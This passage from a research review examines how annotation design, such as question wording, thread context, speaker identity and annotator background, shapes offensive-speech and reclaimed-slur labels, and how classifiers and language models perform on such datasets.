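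The wording of the question mattered more than either cue. In the control group, the share of "yes" answers was 16 points higher for "anyone" than for "you". People evidently know that others may be offended by things that don't bother them. A dataset that asks only about "anyone" will therefore record a lot of offence that its annotators imagine but don't feel. Annotators will mark even message B as offensive if they can picture one gay man who dislikes the word.

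### Showing the conversation

Many guidelines tell annotators to consider context they can't see. Two well-known experiments gave annotators the preceding messages, and the results seem to conflict.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw each comment alone. A separate group also saw the discussion title and the preceding comment. The label differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it. The share labelled toxic rose from 4.4% without context to 6.4% with it.

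In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset. The workers first saw each tweet with all the available earlier messages in its thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without those messages. The share of tweets labelled abusive was 10% with the thread and 18% without it.

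In both the Wikipedia and Twitter studies, context cleared a large minority of the posts that had looked toxic or abusive when read alone. It cleared four of the 11 toxic Wikipedia comments (36%) and at least 672 of the 1,472 abusive tweets (46%). *Graphically Speaking* (2025) treats the two as contrasting findings, and the totals do contrast, but they depend on how many posts look bad to begin with. The Wikipedia total rose because 239 comments had seemed harmless when read alone, and context made nine of them look toxic.

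Context can make a comment seem more hostile or less. "Great argument!" looks like praise until one reads the previous comment, which called somebody stupid. In another exchange, a Twitter user reports that a university trustee claims not to be "totally out" of sympathy for the victims of a sexual abuse case, and another user replies by cursing "those damn victims". The reply seems to attack the victims when read alone, but in the thread it mocks the trustee.

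Too few labels changed in the Wikipedia experiment to show whether context makes comments look more toxic or less. If both were equally likely, 13 changes would split nine to four or more unevenly about 27% of the time. To stop workers from ignoring the earlier comment, Pavlopoulos and colleagues also asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one being labelled, which may have made the workers more alert to toxicity. However, in a larger exercise that used separate sets of 10,000 comments, the share labelled toxic also rose, from 0.6% without context to 1.5% with it.

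There are also reasons to discount the Twitter result a little. Many of the original tweets had disappeared before the researchers looked for the threads, and they recovered only 38% of the abusive tweets, compared with 55% of the others. If the worst abuse was the most likely to disappear, the remaining tweets would include an unusual amount of swearing between friends. Menini and colleagues also note that a smaller share of tweets was abusive in longer threads, 12% after one earlier message and 6% after more than five. But tweets from long threads already looked milder when read alone (14% abusive, against 20%), so the extra context explains only part of this gap.

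Their most useful finding for jokes and slurs is that swear words were less strongly associated with an "abusive" label when annotators could see the thread. The phi coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it. Annotators who lack context seem to use swear words as a substitute for it. This also makes their labels easy for software to imitate. The best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on labels made without context and about 0.76 on labels made with it, even though the classifier could read the thread too.

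In a larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed annotators 10,000 comments from news sites, each with the comment before it. They scored each comment by the share of annotators who called it toxic, and compared the scores with existing labels made without context. With context, the score fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. They describe this as consistent with their 2020 study, although in that study the share of toxic labels rose with context.

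But the earlier labels came from ten annotators per comment and the new ones from five, and that difference alone produces falling scores. Suppose that one reader in ten finds a comment toxic, with or without context. There is then a 65% chance that at least one of ten annotators will call it toxic, but only a 41% chance with five annotators. By chance alone, the score will drop to zero in 38% of such cases and rise from zero in 14%. The ratio of drops to rises is close to the one Xenos and colleagues observed. Their majority labels are less sensitive to the number of annotators, and only 5.3% of those changed, almost the same as in the Wikipedia study.

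Without context, annotators can also mistake criticism of hate for hate. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) had crowd workers label comments as hate, counter-hate (which condemns someone else's hate) or neutral. Of the comments they labelled counter-hate when they could see the previous comment, only 26% got that label when they couldn't. They labelled 55% neutral and 19% hate. Of the comments they labelled hate in context, 34% were labelled neutral without it.

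A thread helps annotators judge what the speaker meant and how the recipient took it, but like Radfar and colleagues' follower records, it is little help in judging how bystanders would react. Menini and colleagues describe someone who announces a plan to stop using a crude word for women, and another person who replies with a line that contains it. They reason that the two are probably friends and that the reply is a joke, but women who read the exchange might still mind.

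### Changing the speaker, the listener and the setting

Message D is a remark that one person might welcome and another might find demeaning, and earlier messages may not help annotators judge it. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) varied the social situation instead. In its example, the speaker is impressed that the listener's English is so good. This is a compliment when a teacher says it to a language student, but when a white person says it to a Black colleague in a meeting, it implies that people who aren't white don't speak English natively.

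The researchers collected 1,000 remarks from a website where people report microaggressions, small slights often made without hostile intent. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, invent two contexts for each remark, one to make it offensive and one to make it harmless. It succeeded for 982 remarks. Annotators rated each remark in both contexts and chose the context that made it worse. The table shows where the chosen contexts were set.

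| Setting | Context that made the remark more offensive | Context that made it less offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Strangers in public | 43.1% | 16.6% |
| Workplace | 27.5% | 5.8% |
| Family | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Other | 21.2% | 6.2% |

The percentages are weaker support for treating friends differently than they look, because GPT-3.5 evidently tended to put friends in the scene it was supposed to make harmless, and the percentages partly measure that tendency. They do agree with O'Dea and colleagues' finding that raters consider slurs less offensive between friends. A proper test of friendship would change only the relationship. In one pair, a man makes a comment about sexy hair to a woman he doesn't know at a party, and then a woman makes it while giving a female friend styling advice, so the speaker's sex and the topic change along with the relationship.

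Some pairs were also less clear-cut than the design intended. For their final test, Zhou and colleagues kept only the combinations of remark and context on which all three annotators agreed, which left 344 out of 1,964. On these, a model that couldn't see the context was right 50% of the time, and the best model that could see it was right 71% of the time. A model without the context can't do better than 50%, because it must give the same answer for both scenes when the words are offensive in one and harmless in the other. The same limit applies to a human annotator who has only the text.

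### How large the effects are

The next table compares the changes in the share of positive answers. The relative change is useful because the studies started from very different levels.

| What changed | Answer | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators saw Twitter's rule (Ross and colleagues) | Hate speech | −7.7, not significant | −19% |
| Annotators saw Twitter's rule (Ross and colleagues) | Should be banned | +15.0 | +85% |
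| "Anyone" replaced "you" (Sap and colleagues) | Offensive | +15.6 | +58% |
| Annotators saw the dialect (Sap and colleagues) | Offensive to anyone | −9.4 | −22% |
| Annotators saw the likely race (Sap and colleagues) | Offensive to anyone | −12.4 | −29% |
| Annotators saw one earlier comment and the title (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | Toxic | +2.0 | +45% |
| Annotators saw the thread (Menini and colleagues) | Abusive | −8.4 | −46% |

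For a dataset maker, showing annotators the thread is probably the change most worth making. It nearly halved the number of abusive labels on Twitter by giving annotators facts about the exchange, without telling them what to conclude. Rewording the question takes no extra work and has a similarly large effect, but the researcher has to know which answer is wanted. The guideline experiments aren't in the table because they measured agreement. A long guideline makes annotators consistent, but they may still agree on the wrong label, which seeing the thread can show them.

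The effect sizes shouldn't be taken as predictions for ordinary posts, because several of these researchers deliberately chose difficult or offensive material, and a random sample contains far fewer posts whose labels could change. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares annotators who think about their own identity before labelling with annotators who disclose it only afterwards. It uses posts that look like ordinary policy talk to most readers but borrow the rhetoric of exclusionary groups, and it describes the effects on such posts as an upper bound for a general collection.

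Recent studies mostly extend the older experiments instead of repeating them. *ModelCitizens* (2025) tests how added conversation affects toxicity ratings and compares annotators inside and outside the target group. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) aims to isolate the effect of a definition on the annotation of biased news articles by keeping the texts, the interface and the annotators constant, which it notes earlier annotation work hadn't done. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues found that language models change more labels when given a competing definition than when given a reworded one.

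None of the experiments with human annotators described here compared a rule based on intent with a rule based on effect. Ross and colleagues compared a rule with no rule, and Röttger and colleagues compared a long rule with a short one. An experiment comparing intent with effect would be cheap. Half of the annotators would judge what the speaker meant, and half would judge how the recipient took it. Both groups would see the same threads and get guidelines of equal length. Their labels for messages like C and D, where the two rules should lead to different results, would show whether annotators apply the rule they are given.

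## Slurs judged by members of the groups they name

Cercas Curry and colleagues wanted annotators who have experienced the prejudice being judged, which for reclaimed slurs means members of the group the slur names. Two studies recruited such annotators and had them judge each post twice, once as if an in-group member had written it and once as if an outsider had. Because the words are the same, any change in an annotator's answer is due to the speaker's group or what the guideline says about it.

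### QueerReclaimLex

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) selected tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. The tweets seemed to use a slur without contempt, but Detoxify, a popular toxicity classifier, had scored them as highly toxic. The researchers cut out the slurs, which left 109 templates, and filled the gaps with eight different words, ranging from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to slurs for trans people, gay men and lesbians that are still taboo.

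The six annotators were all gender-queer, a term that here covers trans and non-binary people. Two of them read each text and marked it harmful, not harmful or uncertain. Under the final labels, 15.5% of the texts were harmful if the speaker was in-group and 82.4% were harmful if the speaker was an outsider.

The guideline may have produced part of this large gap. Dorn and colleagues adapted their definition of "harmful" from Waseem and Hovy's checklist, but made nine of the eleven criteria apply only to out-group speakers, including using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority and stereotyping one. The other two, causing someone reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, apply to everybody. Read strictly, the definition would usually excuse a gay man who used a slur to express real contempt for another gay man. The study's design can't show whether annotators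 would have been just as lenient without it.

The annotators objected to some in-group uses, especially when the speaker applied the slur to another person or to a group. They never objected when an in-group speaker recalled a time somebody had used the slur. They were more lenient toward outsiders who quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to someone else's use of it, and more often answered "uncertain" in those cases.

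The choice of tweets probably widened the gap too. Gender-queer people wrote the originals, and the researchers picked ones that looked harmless. In one template, the speaker says that not all members of the group write code and that "some of us" are really dumb. An outsider would be unlikely to write this except to impersonate a member.

### How models handled the same texts

Dorn and colleagues tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Every prompt for the language models contained the annotators' definition of harm and the text to be judged. A second version also stated whether the speaker was in-group, and a third included that information plus four worked examples.

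Given only the text, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the texts that were harmful from an in-group speaker, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. A program that flagged everything would have done almost as well. Poor results were partly inevitable because the definition makes harm depend on the speaker's group, which this prompt didn't reveal. Detoxify was at a further disadvantage because the researchers had chosen tweets that it scored highly.

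Telling the models the speaker's group had a limited effect. For in-group speakers, GPT-3.5's F1 score on harmful texts (on a scale of 0 to 1) rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, and Llama 2's barely changed. With the worked examples, Llama 2 reached 0.53, the highest score of any model.

The models scored worst on the 464 texts that both annotators said clearly signalled an in-group speaker, with F1 never exceeding 0.24. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models don't use such signals effectively. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because F1 tends to fall when harmful texts are rare. This subset probably contained only 15 harmful texts, since the models' recall scores on it are all multiples of one fifteenth. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.27 on the full set but only 0.06 on the subset. GPT-3.5, given only the text, may have made some use of the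 signals. By a rough calculation from the published scores, it wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in the subset, compared with about 80% in the full set.

There is better evidence that the models reacted to particular words. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels, but at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when they had only the text. The percentage for the models fell when the prompt gave them more information.

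### Three slurs and three communities

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues extended the method to Black people, women and LGBTQIA+ people in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (a slur for gay men), from about 12,000 tweets and several existing datasets. They recruited annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each annotator chose a word that one of their own communities had reclaimed. The paper gives conflicting numbers of annotators, but its table of label counts is consistent with six for the n-word, nine for the b-word and six for the f-word.

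Chance and colleagues gave annotators no definition of hate speech and no training. They told them to answer from their own experience and not as representatives of a community, which makes this descriptive annotation. Annotators said whether an in-group speaker's use of the slur would fit Jeshion's pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. They also said whether the use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what kind of context it appeared in. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the speaker was in-group, and if the speaker was not.

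| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Target of the slur | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Main context | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Another context (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Report if in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report if out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

These are values of Krippendorff's alpha, and none is above 0.33. All the annotators for a slur chose the same type of reclamation for only 3–7% of posts, and in those cases they almost always chose "neither". Average agreement about reporting was slightly higher for in-group speakers, as Chance and colleagues say, but only because of the n-word. For the other two slurs, agreement was higher for outsiders.

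The next table shows how often annotators would have reported a post, calculated from the label counts. It also shows how far their answers were from Perspective's "identity attack" score. If Perspective gives a post 0.8 and half the annotators would report it, the distance is 0.3.

| Slur | Report if in-group | Report if out-group | Distance if in-group | Distance if out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
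| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

So these annotators also made allowances for in-group speakers, although no rule required it. The gap between in-group and out-group speakers was 16 to 30 percentage points, compared with 67 in QueerReclaimLex. The posts differ too much for a clean comparison, but the smaller gap is consistent with Dorn and colleagues' definition having widened the gap in QueerReclaimLex. The annotators did not exempt every in-group post, and still wanted at least a quarter of them reported.

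For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' answers about outsiders than to their answers about Black speakers. Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective in effect scores these posts as if the speaker isn't Black. It gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40, which by these annotators' standard is far too high for posts by Black speakers.

However, the small distance for outsiders doesn't show that Perspective can tell acceptable posts from unacceptable ones. If six annotators answered at random and said "report" 54% of the time, a program that gave every post a score of 0.54 would differ from the share who said "report" by only about 0.17 on average. Perspective's distance was 0.14.

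### What the annotators said

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators, whose answers suggest several reasons for the disagreement. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as a word for cisgender gay men to reclaim, but the study had treated LGBTQIA+ people as one community. QueerReclaimLex has the same problem. Of its four annotators who answered a survey about themselves, only one identified with the slur for trans people that the survey asked about, and two with the slur for lesbians.

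Annotators also filled in missing context differently. One tweet called women the b-word and said they want "a lemonade moment". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade* in 2016, and another thought it was nonsense. An interviewee recalled several flat lines, given without context, that seemed to be about women of colour, and said they couldn't tell whether the lines were hate speech.

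Both interviewees who had labelled the n-word thought that only Black people should use it. One of them added that the form ending in -er signals malice more strongly than the form ending in -a. By contrast, an interviewee who had labelled the f-word said that almost any word could do harm and that derogatory intent mattered most. One interviewee said that removing a post after a complaint might spare one person but harm the people who use the word among themselves, and didn't know how to weigh the two.

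### Why agreement was higher in one study

Dorn and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 for in-group speakers and 0.60 for outsiders, far above anything in Chance and colleagues' table. These kappas don't fit the reported raw agreement of 83% and 69.5%. Under the ordinary formula, a kappa of 0.80 with 83% agreement implies chance agreement of only 15%, but chance agreement must be much higher when most answers are "not harmful". Dorn and colleagues may have used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one annotator says "uncertain".

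Raw agreement is a safer comparison. One can estimate from Chance and colleagues' alphas and label counts that two annotators would have given the same answer about reporting roughly 61–70% of the time for in-group speakers and 47–63% for outsiders. Agreement is still higher in QueerReclaimLex, but by much less than the kappas suggest.

The definition probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed criteria made annotators much more consistent. Dorn and colleagues' annotators had eleven criteria, while the others had only their own idea of hate speech. The templates may also have helped, because a template could appear eight times with only the slur changed, and an annotator could reuse an earlier reading. Chance and colleagues' annotators read 100 separate posts, including some that used a slur in a sense unrelated to reclamation, such as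 British slang for cigarettes.

Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and the other not harmful. That is about a tenth of the 872 possible combinations of template and slur. It isn't clear whether they calculated agreement before or after this step. In either case, the model tests leave out the most disputed texts.

Both studies had so few annotators that replacing one or two could change the figures noticeably, so the results don't justify saying that gender-queer people agree about slurs more than Black people or women do. Chance and colleagues have a stronger case for the narrower claim that recruiting members of the group doesn't by itself produce a reliable gold label.

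### Reclaimed or not, in three languages

Ferrando and colleagues collected posts containing LGBTQ+ terms for MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition for software that detects reclaimed slurs. Five annotators judged each post, and the majority decided whether its terms counted as reclaimed. The organisers recruited 165 native speakers and tried to balance them by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+, so people outside the group also voted.

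The English labels seem unreliable, since annotators barely agreed on them. One of the organisers' examples of reclamation is a post whose writer uses a slur for trans people only when working on cars. Kurrek and colleagues would have classed that as a homonym, because the word there is short for "transmission".

The opposite label, "not reclaimed", covers plain descriptions as well as insults, so it doesn't mean hateful either. In the Italian test posts, for example, 451 of the 456 uses of "trans" were labelled "not reclaimed".

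The organisers ranked the nineteen teams by macro-F1, which averages a system's scores on reclaimed posts and on other posts. Because reclaimed posts are rare, a system can have a good average and still do poorly on the posts that matter here. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports the two scores separately, and the last column of the table gives their system's score on reclaimed posts.

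| Language | Posts labelled reclaimed | Best macro-F1, text only | Best macro-F1, text and profile | Tekanlou and colleagues, reclaimed posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| English | 9% | 0.64 | No profiles supplied | 0.31 |

Tekanlou and colleagues' system detected about a third of the English posts labelled as reclaimed, and fewer than a third of the posts it marked as reclaimed had that label. Its macro-F1 of 0.62 was close to the best in the competition. A platform that used such a system to protect reclaimed slurs would therefore miss most of them, and most of the posts it protected would not contain reclaimed slurs.

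For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the short biography in each author's profile. Of the 24 systems scored both with and without the biographies, 15 did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03, although Ferrando and colleagues had expected them to help. Some teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover", which don't indicate the author's group.

### Who may use the words

All these datasets leave open whether "in-group" is the right boundary for an exemption. The Italian project FAVOLOSA surveyed the public on that question before any annotation. Marra describes the project in *Perspectives and Praxes for Socially Situated NLP* as a case study of reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. For *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, Marra, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) held a focus group with four LGBT+ people, then collected 279 responses to an online questionnaire.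 They classed 132 respondents as LGBT+ and 136 as not, and excluded 11 whose answers were unclear.

Respondents could tick more than one answer to the question of who may legitimately use reclaimed slurs. The options included LGBT+ people, activists, their friends and relatives, entertainers, artists, anyone and no one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Answer | LGBT+ respondents | Other respondents |
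|---|---|---|
| Only LGBT+ people | 16 (12%) | 12 (9%) |
| Anyone | 9 (7%) | 25 (18%) |
| No one | 9 (7%) | 17 (12%) |
| Several options | 98 (74%) | 82 (60%) |

Only about one in eight LGBT+ respondents ticked LGBT+ people and nobody else, which matches the rule Kurrek and colleagues gave their annotators. The true share may be somewhat higher, since a person who also ticked "activists" may have meant LGBT+ activists. Still, most respondents who ticked several options accepted the words among a group that typically included close allies. If a straight friend sent the greeting in message B, Kurrek and colleagues' rule would not count it as reclaimed, but many of these respondents might accept it.

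In written comments, respondents added conditions that a simple list of speakers could not capture. One would allow anyone to use the words if both sides consented and the meaning was clear. Another would accept them from anyone speaking ironically, but not from teachers or public institutions. An LGBT+ respondent did not want them used by LGBT+ people who haven't accepted themselves and direct their shame at others. This description resembles Kotajärvi's account of hostility on 4chan.

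Marra and colleagues distributed the questionnaire through their own academic and personal networks, and the LGBT+ respondents were younger on average than the others, so the percentages don't describe Italy as a whole. Respondents were also stating general principles, and Chance and colleagues' results suggest that they would disagree more when judging a particular post.

### Guessing a speaker's group from a profile

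A rule that exempts in-group speakers is easy to apply when the guideline tells annotators to assume the speaker's group. On a real platform, someone has to find out which group the speaker belongs to. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), who took part in MultiPRIDE, tried to automate this step in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*. They used a language model to estimate whether each tweet and its author's biography suggested that the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community or supported it. They then trained a second model to reproduce these estimates and combined it with a model that detects reclaimed slurs.

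The language model marked about 40% of the tweet authors as affiliated in both Italian and Spanish. The combined system did no better than an ordinary classifier that read the same tweets and biographies. Its macro-F1 on development data was 0.88 against the classifier's 0.90 for Italian, and 0.64 against 0.67 for Spanish, and neither difference was statistically significant. Nobody asked the tweet authors whether the model's guesses were right. Even a correct guess might not determine the label, because "affiliated" included supporters, whom a strict in-group rule doesn't exempt.

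Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping. They used the guesses only for training and did not report on individual users. A platform that applied the rule would have to act on its guess about each person. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identity for this purpose because it supports surveillance. Dorn and colleagues note that publicly classifying people as trans or non-binary can endanger those who conceal it for their safety. A guess held only in a company's database is less exposed than a public label, but it could still leak or be used for another purpose. One person interviewed by Chance and colleagues lost access to Facebook's marketplace and blamed the word "trans" in their profile.

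The errors would also affect some people more than others. Tedeschini and Fasulo reproduce a tweet whose author cheerfully applies a Spanish slur for gay men to himself, which the organisers labelled "reclaimed". His biography gives only his profession, architect, and his city in Colombia. A rule based on biographies would not exempt him, but someone hostile could get an exemption by adding a rainbow flag. People who can't safely come out would lose most, since they are the least likely to declare their group in a profile.

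Guessing an author's race raises similar problems. If a platform inferred race from dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, the inference would not benefit Black authors who write in standard English and might benefit white authors who imitate the dialect.

Dataset makers can avoid profiling authors by recording both answers, as the two studies of group members did. Many posts would get the same label either way, so nobody needs to know who wrote them. For the rest, a moderator could look for evidence in the post itself, such as "us" in the template about coding, although someone outside the group could also write "us".

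## Who the annotators are and how their votes become one label

In several large surveys, researchers have asked annotators about themselves to see whether their identities and beliefs predict their labels. Both do, though the differences between groups are mostly small compared with the differences between individuals.

### Identity, experience and beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The participants also answered questions about their attitudes. The table shows how strongly each characteristic correlated with rating the hostile posts as racist.

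| Characteristic | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Believes that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Believes that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Black, compared with White | Not significant |

Black participants rated the hostile posts as slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). The correlation between race and offensiveness ratings is only about 0.1, compared with −0.51 between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings.

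The correlation with racist beliefs is partly due to overlap between the questionnaire and the posts. The questionnaire measures, among other things, whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the five posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. People who agree with the post will tend to score high on the questionnaire and are unlikely to call their own opinion racist. The result is still a problem for dataset makers, who may be hiring such people without knowing it.

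In a second study, 173 participants rated 571 posts, and the results for hostile posts were similar but weaker. Conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the effect on racism ratings was larger for posts containing the n-word variant that ends in -a. So conservatives were more lenient than liberals toward hostility against Black people but stricter about a dialect that many Black people speak. In the first study, Black and White participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, so balancing annotators by race alone might not have removed this bias.

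Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 Americans, who each rated 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The researchers estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a comment toxic, with the other traits held constant. The last column of the table converts these odds into the number of comments flagged out of 100, assuming that a person without the trait flags 20.

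| Trait | Odds ratio | Comments flagged out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important (compared with not important) | 1.84 | 32 |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 27 |
| Parent | 1.33 | 25 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 22 |
| Has seen toxic content | 0.78 | 16 |

Participants rated random comments rather than comments about their own group, so the ratios measure a general readiness to flag comments, not insight into what hurts a particular group. Very religious people and LGBTQ+ people both flag more, but probably not always for the same reasons. A devout annotator might flag message B, the gay man's greeting, simply for its language. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a lot of abuse compare new comments with worse ones. Participants answered the questions about past abuse after rating the comments, so the comments may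 have influenced those answers.

A better test of insight uses comments about the annotators' own group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) used 25,500 news comments, selected so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. Every comment went to five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five raters who were neither.

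The average differences were small. Compared with raters who belonged to neither group, LGBTQ raters had about 10% higher odds of calling a comment an attack on someone's identity, and African American raters had about 6% higher odds. African American raters were slightly less likely to call a comment an insult, and their toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly.

On some comments, the ratings differed by more than these averages. For about 12% of comments, a group's mean toxicity rating was at least one point away from the outsiders' on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Identity came up in 71% of these comments, compared with about half of the comments on which the means were identical. Some of the gaps are due to chance, because any two panels of five people will sometimes differ by a point. But the company that recruited the raters chose those who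 did best on a 50-question test, which may have made the three panels more alike than the groups they came from.

Annotators' views of the target group also affect their labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues had 857 American adults rate a typical member of eight groups, including women, Muslims and liberals, for warmth and competence. The participants then labelled 56 disputed posts from the Gab Hate Corpus. For each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale, they applied about 3% more hate labels to posts about that group, or roughly 23% more from one end of the scale to the other. Participants who rated a group as more competent also disagreed less with others about those posts. Warmth had no significant effect.

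The study measured competence with a single question about intelligence, and it can't show that respecting a group causes people to notice attacks on it. If respect does have this effect, majority voting will be most likely to miss attacks on a group when most annotators look down on it.

### Countries and individuals

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues had 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English posts. Five people from each country labelled every post, and their majority vote became that country's label. The five countries' labels all matched on only 56.2% of posts.

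On average, two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts. Lee and colleagues also sorted the annotators into random panels of five, regardless of nationality, and two such panels agreed on about 81% of posts. So of the 21 percentage points of disagreement between two countries on average, about 19 would have occurred anyway. Nationality mattered more for some pairs. Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0% of posts, while Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, more than the random panels did.

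Two of the researchers then examined 400 posts that annotators from different countries had labelled differently, and judged why. Sarcasm was the most common reason, ahead of personal bias on divisive subjects. In one British example, a commenter asks whether gay people have cards and whether the cards are sparkly, which could be mockery of gay people or a silly joke about the phrase "gay card". The annotators hadn't explained their answers, so the reasons are the researchers' guesses, and the two initially agreed on them only moderately (a kappa of 0.56).

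*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, an even larger study, also found that individuals differ far more than countries. Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of social media comments. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for wider regions. People who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher ratings, but only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each additional point on a moral questionnaire. By a rough calculation, individuals typically differed from the average by about 0.8 points, so most of the variation between individuals remains unexplained.

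### Are group members a stand-in for the recipient?

Dataset makers who want to label messages by their effect can rarely ask the recipient, so many recruit annotators from the target group instead.

*Activating the Annotator* tested this substitution directly, on a small scale. Its 104 annotators rated posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, and half of them had relevant experience, such as having migrated. The researchers wrote the posts so that people with such experience would plausibly read them differently. Those annotators said the posts felt more relevant to them, but their harm ratings didn't differ significantly from the other annotators' (p = 0.61).

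How annotators prepared made more difference. Some first talked with a chatbot about their experiences and read a short summary of the conversation. They rated harm at 3.12 out of 5 on average, against 2.78 for the rest, and agreed with each other even less (alpha was 0.07, against 0.11). The conversation may have reminded them of things they knew, or led them to think the researchers expected them to find harm.

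Chance and colleagues found that group members are also far from unanimous about slurs, and the TalkLife study showed that outsiders' labels can be far from those of the people who were hurt. Neither result suggests that an annotator can predict a stranger's reaction just by sharing their identity. For example, a gay annotator who has never met the two men in message B knows no more about their friendship than a straight annotator does.

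Group members are better placed to answer a different question, which is how other members would take a message. But dataset makers need enough of them. Suppose that 60% of wheelchair users would find message D, the stranger's kindly meant remark, demeaning. In a randomly chosen panel of five wheelchair users, the majority would still vote that it isn't demeaning 32% of the time. With two or three panellists, the result depends more on who happened to be available than on what the group as a whole thinks.

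Outsiders can learn some of what group members know. In a 2024 experiment, annotators labelled texts with added explanations of hate speech terms that outsiders might not know. Agreement between annotators inside and outside the target groups rose by up to 11.3% on average, as the outsiders' labels moved toward those of the target groups. Such explanations should help annotators recognise coded insults, but won't help them determine whether two people are friends.

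Recruiting group members as paid annotators also exposes them to abuse about themselves. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by drawing only 30% of their comments from those that software had scored as probably toxic.

### Combining the answers

The usual majority vote is simple and works well when the minority has made careless mistakes. But it also discards anything the minority understood and the majority missed, and users of the gold labels cannot recover it.

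A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each category. If two of three annotators choose "hate" and one chooses "offensive", the label is 0.67 hate and 0.33 offensive, and a model can learn to predict these shares. But *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a share doesn't show who disagreed or why. A soft label of 0.4 looks the same whether the dissenters are careless or are the only gay annotators on the panel.

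Another method is to train a model to predict each annotator's label separately. The model learns from the text and from how each person tends to label. Researchers can then average the predictions across all annotators, which largely reproduces the majority label, or compare the predictions for different groups.

Gordon and colleagues built on this idea with what they call jury learning:

1. The person running the model decides who should sit on a jury of, say, twelve people. Six might be women, or four might belong to the group that a post is about.
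2. The software picks annotators from the dataset who fit that description.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the new post and averages the predictions into a verdict.
4. It repeats this with many different juries of the same composition and reports the median verdict, along with how often the juries disagreed.

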